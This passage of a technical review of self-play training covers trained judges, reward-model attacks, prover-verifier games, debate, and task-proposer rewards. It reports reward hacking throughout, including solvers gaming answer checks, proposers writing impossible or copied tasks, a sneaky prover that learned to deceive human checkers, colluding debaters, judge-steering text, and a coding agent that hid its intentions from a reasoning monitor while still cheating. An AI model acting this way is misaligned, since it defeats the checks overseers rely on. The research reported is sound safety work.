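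The judge's votes are useful because the program can't recognize a correct paraphrase. But SPELL also trains the judge, rewarding each vote that agrees with the majority of the eight. Suppose the judge accepts a certain wrong answer 70% of the time. A majority of the eight votes then accepts it about 81% of the time, and whenever that happens, training makes the judge more likely to accept it again.

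On its own, this would reinforce wrong rejections as much as wrong acceptances. But in exploratory runs, Yang and colleagues saw the errors build up until the judge accepted every answer, a failure they call "verifier self-delusion". The errors probably shifted toward acceptance because the solver earns full reward for answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The solver therefore produces more of them, and the judge is then trained further to accept them.

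Their remedy is to train the judge mainly on cases where its majority vote agrees with the program, keeping only a limited sample of the disagreements. The hope is that habits learned where text matching works will carry over to paraphrases, where it doesn't. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over several benchmarks of long-document questions, support a modest version of this claim:

| Version | Average score |
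|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 |
| Text matching only, no judge | 44.0 |
| Judge trained without the consistency check | 45.7 |
| Judge used but not trained | 46.8 |
| Judge trained with the consistency check | 47.2 |

Training the judge on its own votes was 1.1 points worse than leaving it untrained. With the consistency check, training was only 0.4 points better. For a developer with a similar task, having a judge matters more than training it, and the safe default is to leave it untrained. Replacing the text match with a much larger outside model, gpt-oss-120b, produced the same average of 47.2, which suggests that comparing an answer with a reference is easy enough for a small model. Training a judge may help more on harder grading tasks, but the risks are also greater there.

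The table shows a loss of 1.5 points without the check, much smaller than the collapse in the exploratory runs, for which Yang and colleagues give no figures. They also report that the judge and the program disagreed less as training went on. The judge may have become more accurate, but it may also have started rejecting good paraphrases, as the program does. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the proposer was moving towards questions whose answers are easy to match.

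The program can also be wrong, because it compares the answer with a reference that the same model wrote. If the reference is wrong, the program and the judge can make the same error. The solver can also game the program. When a looser version rewarded any fragment of the reference, the solver learned to write phrases such as "The answer is". The stricter version requires the complete reference to appear somewhere in the answer, but a solver could satisfy it by listing every plausible candidate. SPELL trains without a KL penalty, so it relies mostly on these checks to keep the model from drifting.

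### Hardening the judge against an attacker

In J-Zero and SPELL, a weakness in the judge comes to light only after the solver has found it and training has rewarded it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for the weaknesses beforehand. They train an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. Let *r*₁ be the target's score, *r*₂ the second model's score, and *T* the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers. The attacker earns

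*r*₁ − λ × *r*₂ if *r*₁ > *T*, and *r*₁ − *C* otherwise,

where λ is usually above 1 and *C* is large enough that the second case always pays less. With λ = 2, a bad answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 earns 5. A good answer that both models score at 1 earns −1.

In an artificial test of the attack, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. An attack counted as a success only if the target rated the answer above average while the stand-in placed it among the worst few percent. With four attempts per prompt, the attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. A policy trained in the ordinary way, for three times as long as was useful, had a 1.3% success rate, and a method that swaps words for synonyms never succeeded. Against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, the attack worked more than 80% of the time. Some of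 the successful answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an above-average ordinary answer and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A language model could then train against the repaired reward model for three times as many steps as usual without reward hacking.

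The same study suggests that skipping the attacker and just penalizing answers on which two reward models disagree would work poorly. Disagreement is a good sign of a bad answer mainly when it is extreme. For ordinary answers, it had almost no relation to quality (a correlation of −0.05), while for the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70.

The attacker has no reason to look for bad answers that fool both reward models, because such an answer scores 1 and 1 and so earns −1, the same as a good answer. Shared errors limited the panels of judges in a similar way. In the artificial setting, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors. When the attack stops working, it therefore shows only that this attacker can't find any more weaknesses that the second model lacks.

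*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a related benefit from adversarially training the reward model. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters trained with such a reward model drifted less per token from their reference model, and another language model preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training reduced the drift further but did not significantly change the preference. One would expect less drift if much of the easy reward had previously come from strange answers far from the reference.

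In both studies, the attacks come before the language model's own training. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, which Wang and colleagues describe, the reward model and the language model instead keep taking turns training against each other. This keeps the reward model up to date without new human labels in every round, but it again raises the question of where reliable labels come from.

### Prover–verifier games: an opponent paid to cheat

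Where an answer key exists, it can supply the labels for training the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI built a three-sided game on grade-school maths. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions, and a sneaky prover for wrong ones, when a small judge called the verifier rates them as convincing. The verifier, which grades without the key, then trains on both provers' solutions to predict which are correct, and the rounds repeat.

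The sneaky prover shows the verifier errors that look most like correct work, and ordinary samples rarely contain such errors. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under time pressure also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The same training had therefore produced a model that was better at deceiving people, and a developer who runs this game has to make sure the sneaky prover is never released.

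The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. A solution that a weak verifier can follow has to spell out its steps, and a correct solution that the verifier rejects gets no extra reward. This method is a poor choice when correctness is all that matters and a program can check it. It makes more sense when someone will later have to rely on the reasoning without an answer key.

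Bukharin and colleagues object that the method works only on tasks with a rule-based check, so it can't train a general reward model. This is true of training the verifier, which needs an answer key in every round. A verifier trained on maths could still be applied to problems without a key, but its resistance to sneaky solutions might not carry over.

### Debate: two copies before one judge

Training with debate doesn't require an answer key. Two debaters defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018, assuming it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Debate suits self-play because one model can argue both sides.

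Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael tested it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The questions were about long stories that the debaters could read but the judge, a GPT-4 model, could not. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they chose. The researchers used a variant of DPO to train the model to favour arguments that the judge found more convincing, whichever answer those arguments supported.

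After training, the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained persuaders, called consultants, that argued for an assigned answer with no opponent. Better consultants did not make the judge more accurate.

A simple model explains the difference. Let *s* be a model's persuasive skill, and let *t* be the advantage the correct answer has because the story contains better evidence for it. In a debate between copies, the log-odds that the judge picks the correct answer are *t* + *s* − *s*, or just *t*. With *t* = 1, the judge is right 73% of the time, however persuasive the copies become. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time has no opponent to cancel its skill. As *s* grows, the judge becomes more likely to believe whichever answer the consultant argues for, and accuracy falls towards 50%.

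In this model, debate training protects accuracy but can't raise it unless *t* also grows, for example because the debaters learn to find decisive quotations. The 4-point rise suggests that *t* grew slightly. The experiment covers only one kind of task, in which the debaters' main advantage was access to a text. It doesn't cover the more important case of tasks on which the debaters can reason better than the judge.

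### Collusion between copies

Two copies of a model have little reason to go easy on each other in a strictly zero-sum debate, because a debater that withholds a winning rebuttal loses reward, and training makes the rebuttal more likely next time. But if both sides also earn reward for politeness or for finishing quickly, the copies can do well by hardly arguing.

Shared ignorance is a more likely problem, and it looks the same to an observer. If both copies treat a false claim as true, neither will challenge it, even though a challenge would win. Assigning sides helps somewhat, because a debater then has to search for flaws in answers it would otherwise accept. Using a second model from another family may help more, although judges from different families shared many errors, and debaters may too.

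### Arguments too tangled to refute

The zero-sum reply also depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can prevent this by making an argument with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step fails, and the dishonest debater may not know either. To a judge, this looks the same as a sound argument that the opponent can't rebut.

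In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick an estimate it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the hundred-step case, the estimator can rate every step 97% likely. If the steps are independent, those estimates make the whole argument only about 5% likely, and the prover has to show which estimate is wrong.

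The same example shows the limit of the method. If the right figure was 99% per step, the argument is 37% likely, so an error of two percentage points in each estimate changes the result sevenfold. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, but only under the stability assumption that the main claim does not depend on such small errors. An honest prover needs an argument that still holds when the estimates are slightly wrong, and some true claims may not have one. The result is also purely theoretical, so whether trained models would learn the honest strategies is still unknown.

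### Persuasion that outruns truth

A debater may be more persuasive on one side than on the other, although the simple model of debate assumes that both copies are equally persuasive whichever side they take. A debater that is free to invent can choose the most convincing story, while an honest one has to work with the facts. If training raises persuasive skill faster on the wrong side, the judge's accuracy falls even though the rules are the same for both sides. Checking quotations by program, as in the story experiment, removes one advantage of lying, but a true quotation can still mislead out of context.

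Some text can sway a judge's decision without making an argument. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Shi and colleagues in which optimized text inside an answer steered language-model judges towards the attacker's choice on several benchmarks. An opposing debater could point out the manipulation, but this would help only if the judge still responded to arguments.

A judge that reads the model's reasoning instead of its arguments faces the same pressure. Baker and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, found that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught reward hacking better than one that saw only its actions. When training rewarded the agent for satisfying the monitor, the agent learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and went on reward hacking.

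The developer can detect these problems by measuring the judge's accuracy at every saved version, using questions with known answers that are kept out of training. The debaters' win rates against each other don't reveal them. If the debaters beat their older versions increasingly often while the judge's accuracy stays flat or falls, they are learning to persuade the judge without making it more accurate, and further training will probably make the reward worse.

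## Rewarding the model that writes the tasks

When a model also writes the tasks, the developer has to score tasks as well as answers. Ideally the proposer's reward would measure how much the solver learns from each task, but measuring that takes a lot of compute. SOAR, a system that *CompassPlay* rebuilt for comparison, trains copies of the solver on each group of new tasks and rewards the proposer for how much they improve. The rebuilt version needed 16 extra training runs per step. Most systems use the solve rate instead, because they have already measured it. But a proposer that gets more reward when the solver fails can write tasks that are impossible, ambiguous or needlessly complicated, and the solver learns little from any of them.

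### What the common rewards pay for

Let *s* be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The simplest reward is the failure rate, 1 − *s*, which the basic version of Language Self-Play effectively uses. R-Zero rewards closeness to one half, using 1 − 2|*s* − ½|. Absolute Zero also uses the failure rate, but gives no reward if every attempt fails.

| Solve rate | Failure rate | Closeness to one half | Failure rate, impossible tasks excluded |
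|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is simply the solver's failure rate, a task that nobody can solve earns the maximum, such as a question with a missing fact or a wrong answer key.

Rewarding the proposer when the solver's success rate is close to one half removes that incentive, but it also rewards questions the solver can only guess at. If the solver knows nothing about a true-or-false question, it guesses right about half the time, and the proposer earns the full reward. An ambiguous question earns the same reward if half of the solver's attempts follow each reading.

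The third reward is 0.9 for any task that the solver gets right one time in ten, whatever the reason. The task may need a new idea, but it may also offer ten options that the solver can only guess between, or require a routine calculation so long that the solver usually makes a mistake.

The exclusion also depends on having an answer key. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes training without one, where the proposer is still rewarded for problems that are solvable but not trivial. If the most common answer serves as the key, no question can have a solve rate of 0. When the solver gives eight different answers to an unanswerable question, one of them has to be the key, so the measured solve rate is 1/8 and the third reward is 0.875. Rewarding closeness to one half gives only 0.25, so it is safer here, although it still rewards ambiguity.

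With few attempts per task, chance also affects the proposer's reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the solver makes *k* attempts, the third reward averages (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For eight attempts, this is 0.07 at *p* = 0.01, 0.47 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.50 at *p* = 0.5, with a peak of 0.65 at about *p* = 0.25. The average reward is therefore highest for much easier tasks than the table suggests, because very hard ones usually produce eight failures and receive no reward. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to about *p* = 0.06, so measuring solve rates more precisely also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks.

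### Self-Guided Self-Play: a third role

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that self-play stops improving in long runs because the proposer learns to exploit solve-rate rewards. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a guide that scores each task's quality. The goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in the proof language Lean. The theorems are automatic translations of maths problems, mostly at school, competition and undergraduate level. The researchers removed the easy ones and those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable because of translation errors.

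The solver, proposer and guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. A round works as follows:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a related theorem that should be easier.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and the compiler marks them.
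3. Each new theorem gets a solve-rate score of 1 − *s*, or 0 if every attempt failed or its solve rate is in the top 30% of the batch.
4. The guide gives up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion, and 1 for having no redundant premises. A highly complex conclusion reduces the whole score to 0.
5. The proposer's reward is the product of the two scores, rescaled within the batch. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.

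Because the scores are multiplied, a theorem with a badly tangled conclusion earns 0 no matter how difficult it is. But difficulty can make up for irrelevance. A simple and directly useful theorem scores 7 with the guide (4 + 2 + 1) and earns 3.5 if half the attempts succeed (7 × 0.5). A simple theorem unrelated to the target scores 4 (1 + 2 + 1) and also earns 3.5 if one attempt in eight succeeds (4 × 0.875).

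*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also multiplies its scores, which measure validity, correctness and structure. The structure score compares a new problem with problems that are currently moderately difficult for the solver. The paper reports better results with this approach than with a reward based on the solve rate.

### 200 rounds on 3,323 theorems

The main baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained the solver in the same way on the same theorems but without any generated ones. After about 4 million model outputs, it had proved 1,977 of the 3,323 theorems. SGS proved almost 10% of the remaining 1,346 after 8 million outputs. This comparison favors SGS, because those 1,346 are the theorems the baseline had not proved, and SGS had about twice as many outputs.

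After 6.3 million outputs, SGS had also proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did in four attempts at each. This is impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the model had practised on these theorems for many rounds, and a theorem counted as solved if the model had ever proved it. The result shows what self-play can do with a fixed list of problems, but is weak evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

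To estimate where each method would end up with unlimited computing power, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved so far:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the number of outputs, *R*₀ the starting solve rate, *A* the ceiling, *C*ₘ the midpoint of the rise, and *B* its steepness. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher for SGS than for the reinforcement learning baseline, and SGS passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

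The researchers tested the fit by removing data. Dropping the last 30% of the run lowered the SGS ceiling by 1.6%, and fits to random halves of the data varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. A 7% advantage is well outside this range. But these tests don't measure how much the ceiling would change if someone repeated the whole run, and they assume the curve has the right shape.

### Which part does the work

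Bailey and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Proposer sees target | Proposer trained | Guide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No better than reinforcement learning alone |
| Yes | No | No | Better than reinforcement learning |
| Yes | Yes | No | Better still, fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Best, fitted ceiling 67.1% |

Showing the proposer an unsolved target made the biggest difference. Without one, it wrote plenty of theorems that were hard for the solver, but practising on them didn't help the solver with the targets. A frozen proposer that saw the targets did help at first, but as the solver improved, fewer and fewer of the proposer's theorems were hard enough to train on, and the system reverted to ordinary reinforcement learning.

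Without the guide, the share of theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. "A or B" is true if either part is true, so the proposer can probably make an ordinary fact look hard by hiding it among false alternatives. The version without the guide produced far more solvable theorems for training than full SGS but solved fewer targets, so it would have looked better to anyone tracking only the amount of usable training data.

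The effect on the final result was much smaller. The gap between 65.5% and 67.1% is no larger than the shift from dropping the last 30% of the data. SGS was ahead of the version without a guide throughout the run, so the guide probably helps, but it's unclear from these figures how much. The low share of "or" conclusions in the full system is weak evidence of better tasks, because the guide is instructed to penalize them.

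### When the solver stops varying its answers

The proposer can also lose its reward because of how the solver trains. Suppose the solver proves each of two theorems in half of its attempts, so the proposer earns a solve-rate score of 0.5 for each. If the solver then settles on one way of answering, it may always prove the first theorem and never the second. The solver's average success rate is unchanged, but the proposer now earns nothing for either theorem.

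This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. The solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell rapidly. Solve rates bunched at 0 and 1, so the proposer had almost nothing to learn from. The fitted ceiling was about the same as CISPO's without self-play.

The solver's entropy stayed stable under the method SGS normally uses, which ignores theorems that the solver already proves more than half the time. A steady supply of new theorems also seems to have helped, because entropy declined when the same method ran without them. For developers who prefer a method like CISPO, the researchers suggest adding a reward for varied outputs or a KL penalty towards the original model, but they tested neither.

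A reward based on the plain failure rate would not disappear in this way, but it would be highest for theorems that the solver never proves, so the proposer would keep learning to write more of them. Tracking the share of tasks with a solve rate of exactly 0 or 1 gives an early warning of both problems.

### Could the proposer fool the guide?

The guide is a language model, and the proposer trains to raise the guide's score, so reward hacking is possible here too. The proposer doesn't seem to have found a way to fool the guide in the 200-round run. The guide's scores started high and stayed high, while the solve-rate score rose. The proposer's conclusions stayed about as short and simple as those of the targets, and the solver kept proving new theorems.

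But this run was a fairly gentle test, because the scores were high from the beginning and the proposer therefore had little to gain by fooling the guide. High scores would also look the same whether the tasks were good or the guide was wrong. The two independent measurements, length and the share of "or" conclusions, cover faults that the guide's instructions already mention. Relevance accounts for five of the guide's eight points, and nobody reports having checked it by hand late in the run.

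For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the solver trained on more of the related theorems as it got closer to proving each target. This would happen if those theorems were relevant and helped the solver prove the target. It would also happen if the solver were simply improving in that area of mathematics, because both the target and its related theorems would become easier.

The guide also relied on more human help than the name "self-guidance" suggests. Bailey and colleagues first did a long test run, read the theorems it produced, and changed the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model followed the required output format only 54.7% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen guide can prevent a failure its designers have already seen, but it's less clear whether the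 guide would catch a new one.

The researchers expect a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, where the most useful stepping stones may change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to favour tasks that soon led to a solved target. This would tie it to real progress, but would also add another model that learns, with the risks seen in J-Zero's trained judge.

### Language Self-Play: adding a quality score

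A guide is harder to build for open-ended requests, where no compiler can check the answers. Kuba and colleagues show how the proposer's requests changed in the basic version of Language Self-Play. After 500 iterations, it wrote a sensible question about Montessori classrooms. After 1,000, it wrote a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it wrote a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The solver replied that the last two were nearly impossible but still sketched an answer to each.

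To stop runs from degenerating, the researchers added a quality score. The frozen reference model gives one point for each of seven criteria. Two concern the request, such as whether it is clear and specific, and five concern the answer. The solver receives this score on top of its usual reward, and the proposer receives the average score across the solver's answers.

The new score discourages gibberish, but the submarine request is clear and specific, so it would still score well as a request. Adding the scores also gives the proposer a reward of *Q* − *V*, where *Q* is the average quality score and *V* is the reward model's average score for the solver's answers. The proposer therefore does best with requests whose answers get high scores from the frozen model and low scores from the reward model. The attacker that Bukharin and colleagues trained to expose bad reward models was rewarded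 for the same kind of disagreement. A quality score that covered only the request would avoid this incentive.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are win rates against the original model. A model that had not improved would win about a third of the time, because ties count separately.

| Starting point | Before self-play | Without quality score | With quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
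| Model already trained on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

AlpacaEval, the benchmark used here, has 805 prompts, so the difference in the first row is about four answers. In the second row it is about 25 answers, which is better evidence for the quality score. But most of the improvement over the starting model came from the 80 prompts in one part of the benchmark, Vicuna, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Performance fell on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues think the proposer's orderly, structured style may be the cause. If so, the quality score may have contributed, since it rewards that style.

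### Anchoring the proposer to human examples

Developers can also influence the proposer by changing what it reads. R-Few (Yu et al., December 2025) keeps R-Zero's reward for solve rates near one half but shows the proposer zero to five human-written examples each time it writes a question. The examples come from a pool of 1% or 5% of WebInstruct's 232,000 questions, so the larger pool has about 11,600. Prompts with no examples leave the proposer some freedom to explore.

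These are average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% pool | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% pool | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

SPICE's proposer bases its tasks on documents instead of example questions, and SPICE did slightly better than R-Few on the smaller model. On the larger model, R-Few matched General-Reasoner, which trained on all of WebInstruct, while using a twentieth of the human data.

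R-Few's gains can't all be attributed to anchoring, because its solver also trains directly on the human examples, with extra weight, and practises only on questions of medium difficulty. No published version gives the solver the same examples while hiding them from the proposer, so it's hard to separate the effect of anchoring the proposer from that of training the solver on the examples. Removing the restriction to medium difficulty lowered the larger model's maths average from 71.0 to 69.1. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered it to 68.0, close to R-Zero's average of 67.6 on the same benchmarks. Human examples therefore seem to help most when the proposer is also learning.

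The clearest sign that anchoring changes the proposer's behaviour is that R-Zero's questions became much longer during training, while R-Few's stayed about the same length. Anchoring also gives the developer some control, since examples from a particular subject tended to improve the solver most in that subject.

### Anchoring to hard problems, and the temptation to copy

SGS anchors its proposer to problems the solver can't yet solve. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for programming. It starts with 146 coding problems that its baseline models failed to solve in 100 attempts. The proposer reads one of these and writes an easier version, which GASP keeps if the solver succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of the easier problem. It doesn't see the original at this step, so it can't copy it. The reward for the harder version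 peaks when the solver succeeds 10% of the time.

The three training runs together solved 11 of the 146 problems, though one saved version of the model often solved a problem that the next one didn't. On a separate set of problems, the solver found a correct program within 20 attempts 33.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero. The researchers picked the best version of each run using that test set, so both figures may be somewhat too high.

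The proposer's harder problems were often disappointing. In one original problem, the task was to find how far a person in iron armour could move through a grid of magnets. The task in the easier version was to find the largest connected open area in a maze. The harder version added diagonal connections and "additional complex patterns of walls", which makes the problem longer and vaguer without adding much of a new idea. Jana and colleagues say that models often increase difficulty by adding more constraints, and suggest using a judge to score the tasks, much like the guide in SGS.

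A proposer can exploit an anchor by copying it. *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 theorems as SGS, but showed the proposer theorems that the solver had already proved. Its reward estimated whether training on a new theorem would change the solver in the same direction as training on the proof of the theorem shown. A copy of the theorem shown scores extremely well. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, and an earlier check found that most differed from the original only in their names.

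Multiplying the reward by one minus the word overlap with the original kept the copying rate below 0.5% later in training. After 150 iterations, this version had solved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for a reward based on difficulty alone. Each was run only once, so the difference of 21 theorems could easily be due to chance. SGS has some built-in protection against copying because its proposer is given only unsolved theorems. The solver usually fails on a copy of an unsolved theorem, so the copy usually gets no reward.

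In its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* avoided the problem by hiding the anchor, a set of 32 maths problems, from the proposer. The reward compared each new task with these problems. Over three runs, average accuracy was 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on maths than with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. But the new reward takes more computing time, and when both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, its lead was only 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on maths.

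## Deciding which generated tasks enter training

A reward for the proposer affects only the tasks it writes later, so the developer also has to decide which existing tasks the solver should train on. In Self-Guided Self-Play, for example, a low score from the guide discouraged the proposer from writing tangled theorems, but the solver could still train on those it had already written. A data gate keeps bad tasks out of training.

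Much of the evidence on filtering generated tasks comes from Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Absolute Zero runs a program to decide whether a task enters training, while R-Zero uses how often the solver's answers agree with each other.

### Two loops and their gates

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write short Python programs and to reason about them. When solving a task, the model sees two of three things (a program, its input and its output) and has to supply the third. Python runs the program before the task is used. The task enters training if the program finishes without an error, returns something, uses no package from a banned list, and gives the same output on a second run. Running the program also produces the correct answer.

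The second run catches only some programs with random output. A program that prints heads or tails at random gives the same output twice half the time. With four runs, all the outputs would match one time in eight.

Without any human-written tasks, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. But the gate tests only whether a task has a definite answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. Such a program passes every check. Even if the proposer earned no reward for it, it stays in the store of past tasks that the system uses to fill short batches.

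*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses maths questions in ordinary language, which no interpreter can run. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. A question enters training if three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one, which serves as the label. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round and that this share declined as the questions got harder.

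Huang and colleagues expected the gate to remove flawed questions as well as very easy and very hard ones, because widely scattered answers often mean that a question is ambiguous. Turning the gate off lowered the average maths score from 49.1 to 47.4 and the average general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. This test can't show whether the gate helped by removing flawed questions or by controlling difficulty.

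### Agreeing on a wrong answer

*Survive or Collapse* uses a more gradual version of R-Zero's self-consistency reward. The solver answers each task 16 times, and each answer earns the fraction of the 16 samples that gave it. If ten samples give the right answer and six give the same wrong one, the right answers earn 0.625 each and the wrong ones 0.375. If all 16 give the same wrong answer, each earns 1, the highest possible reward.

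GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages:

| Samples | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 right, 6 with the same error | 0.625 | 0.375 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 right, 10 with the same error | 0.375 | 0.625 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 1 right, 15 with the same error | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| 16 with the same error | – | 1 | – | 0 |

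With ten right answers, a ground-truth reward of 1 or 0 would produce the same advantages. With six right answers or one, every advantage would have the opposite sign. So when only two answers compete, self-consistency trains the solver correctly if the majority is right and in exactly the wrong direction if it is not.

While all sixteen samples share the error, the solver learns nothing more from the task under either self-consistency or a ground-truth reward. If one later sample happens to be right, a ground-truth reward would give it an advantage of +3.87 and start to undo the error, whereas self-consistency gives it −3.87 and makes the right answer even rarer.

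Training on self-consistency can still improve a solver that is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes are scattered. If four of sixteen samples are right and the other twelve all give different wrong answers, each right sample gets a reward of 0.25 and each wrong one gets 0.0625.

### Seven runs with and without a gate

*Survive or Collapse*, by Sophia Pu and colleagues, tests whether the gate or the reward prevents collapse. Qwen3-4B-Base served as both proposer and solver, and the solver predicted the output of Python programs. The solver's reward came from either ground truth or self-consistency. The proposer's reward was the solver's failure rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. The gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format entered training.

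The researchers repeated the runs on a twin task in a tiny invented language with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is −5. The model could not have learned this language beforehand, and each expression has at most one correct value. The twin's gate admitted an expression only if it had a value at each of 25 test points, which excludes many expressions that divide by zero.

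| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Ground truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Ground truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Ground truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
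| Claimed output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Starting model | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

The model learned in every gated Python run, and replacing ground truth with self-consistency lowered the score by only 4 percentage points. Every ungated Python run ended far below the starting model, even the one that used ground truth for both roles. Tests of two related skills, finding an input and writing code, showed the same split.

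Each of the twin results comes from 150 held-out expressions, so it has a standard error of about 0.04. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are much larger than that, but the gated runs' lead over the starting model is only about two standard errors.

### How the ungated runs failed

With self-consistency as the reward, the solver settled on consistent but wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the average reward minus the true accuracy. In both ungated Python runs, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning nearly all the samples agreed and were wrong. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent this.

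The gate probably helps because an admitted program has one definite output. Even if the solver is often wrong, its correct samples all match, while its errors may differ from one another. A program that crashes has no correct output, so any answer the samples agree on is meaningless.

The ungated Python runs with ground truth failed in another way, because the proposer wrote programs whose output depends on something outside the code. For instance, Python can print a set of words in a different order each time it runs, so the recorded output is only one of several possibilities. The solver often fails on such programs, which earns the proposer a high reward. As these programs filled the training pool, the solver's reward came to depend largely on luck.

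Purely random rewards explain why the solver stopped improving, but not why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero, because they wouldn't favour any particular answer. Training on the ungated pool presumably also rewarded some useless habit, which Pu and colleagues don't identify. On the twin task, where an expression can't have two values, solvers trained on ground truth stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate.

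Among the ungated Python runs with self-consistency, the one whose proposer had access to ground truth collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which let the solver reach agreement sooner. Because the solver's reward does not depend on correctness, reaching agreement sooner speeds up the collapse.

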